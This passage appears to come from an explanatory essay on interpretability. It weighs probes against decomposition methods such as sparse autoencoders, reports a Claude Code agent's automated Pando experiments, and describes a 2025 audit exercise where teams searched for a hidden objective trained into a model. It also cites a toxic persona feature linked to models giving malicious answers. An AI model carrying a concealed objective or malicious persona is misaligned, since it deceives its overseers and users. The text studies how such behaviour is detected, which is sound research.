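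Zhong and colleagues let Claude Code try to improve on the best Pando results for about 25 hours. It tested 78 variants for roughly 600 dollars. The final version was right 82.7% of the time on the car-buying decisions the agent used for development, compared with 80.7% for RelP. On the other two subjects, the gain was 1.4 points. The agent discarded more than 45 attempts, including some with autoencoder features and attention weights, and didn't find any new source of information about the rules. Automation has made these experiments cheap, but it hasn't yet made decomposition competitive on this task. A newer model might do better, and one benchmark isn't enough to decide the question.

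The last argument is the hardest for defenders of simpler methods to answer. A probe finds only what its designer thought to look for, while an inventory of components could reveal a problem that nobody had thought to test for. testingthewaters points out that finding such problems was among the field's original aims. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues hoped that reverse engineering would expose harmful behaviour before users ran into it, perhaps even in models that didn't exist yet.

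Some evidence suggests that decomposition does help more. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes a 2025 exercise in which teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. The team that could only send the model ordinary prompts failed. When the researchers later compared eight techniques, analysing the training data and autoencoder features worked best. Keyword search worked only for someone who knew what to look for. This fits DeepMind's experience that autoencoders are good for discovery. It may also explain why the same tools did badly on Pando, where the only thing to discover was which of ten known fields mattered.

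But the teams knew there was something to find, and the way the researchers planted the objective made its source easier to trace than it would be in an ordinary model. Searching the training data also worked without any decomposition, although outside auditors rarely have that data. A real test would be to publish a warning based on a model's components before any user or tester had seen the behaviour, then see whether it appeared. The toxic persona feature came close to meeting this standard, because its activation rose before the main test detected any misalignment, but the researchers had found it by studying models that already gave malicious answers.
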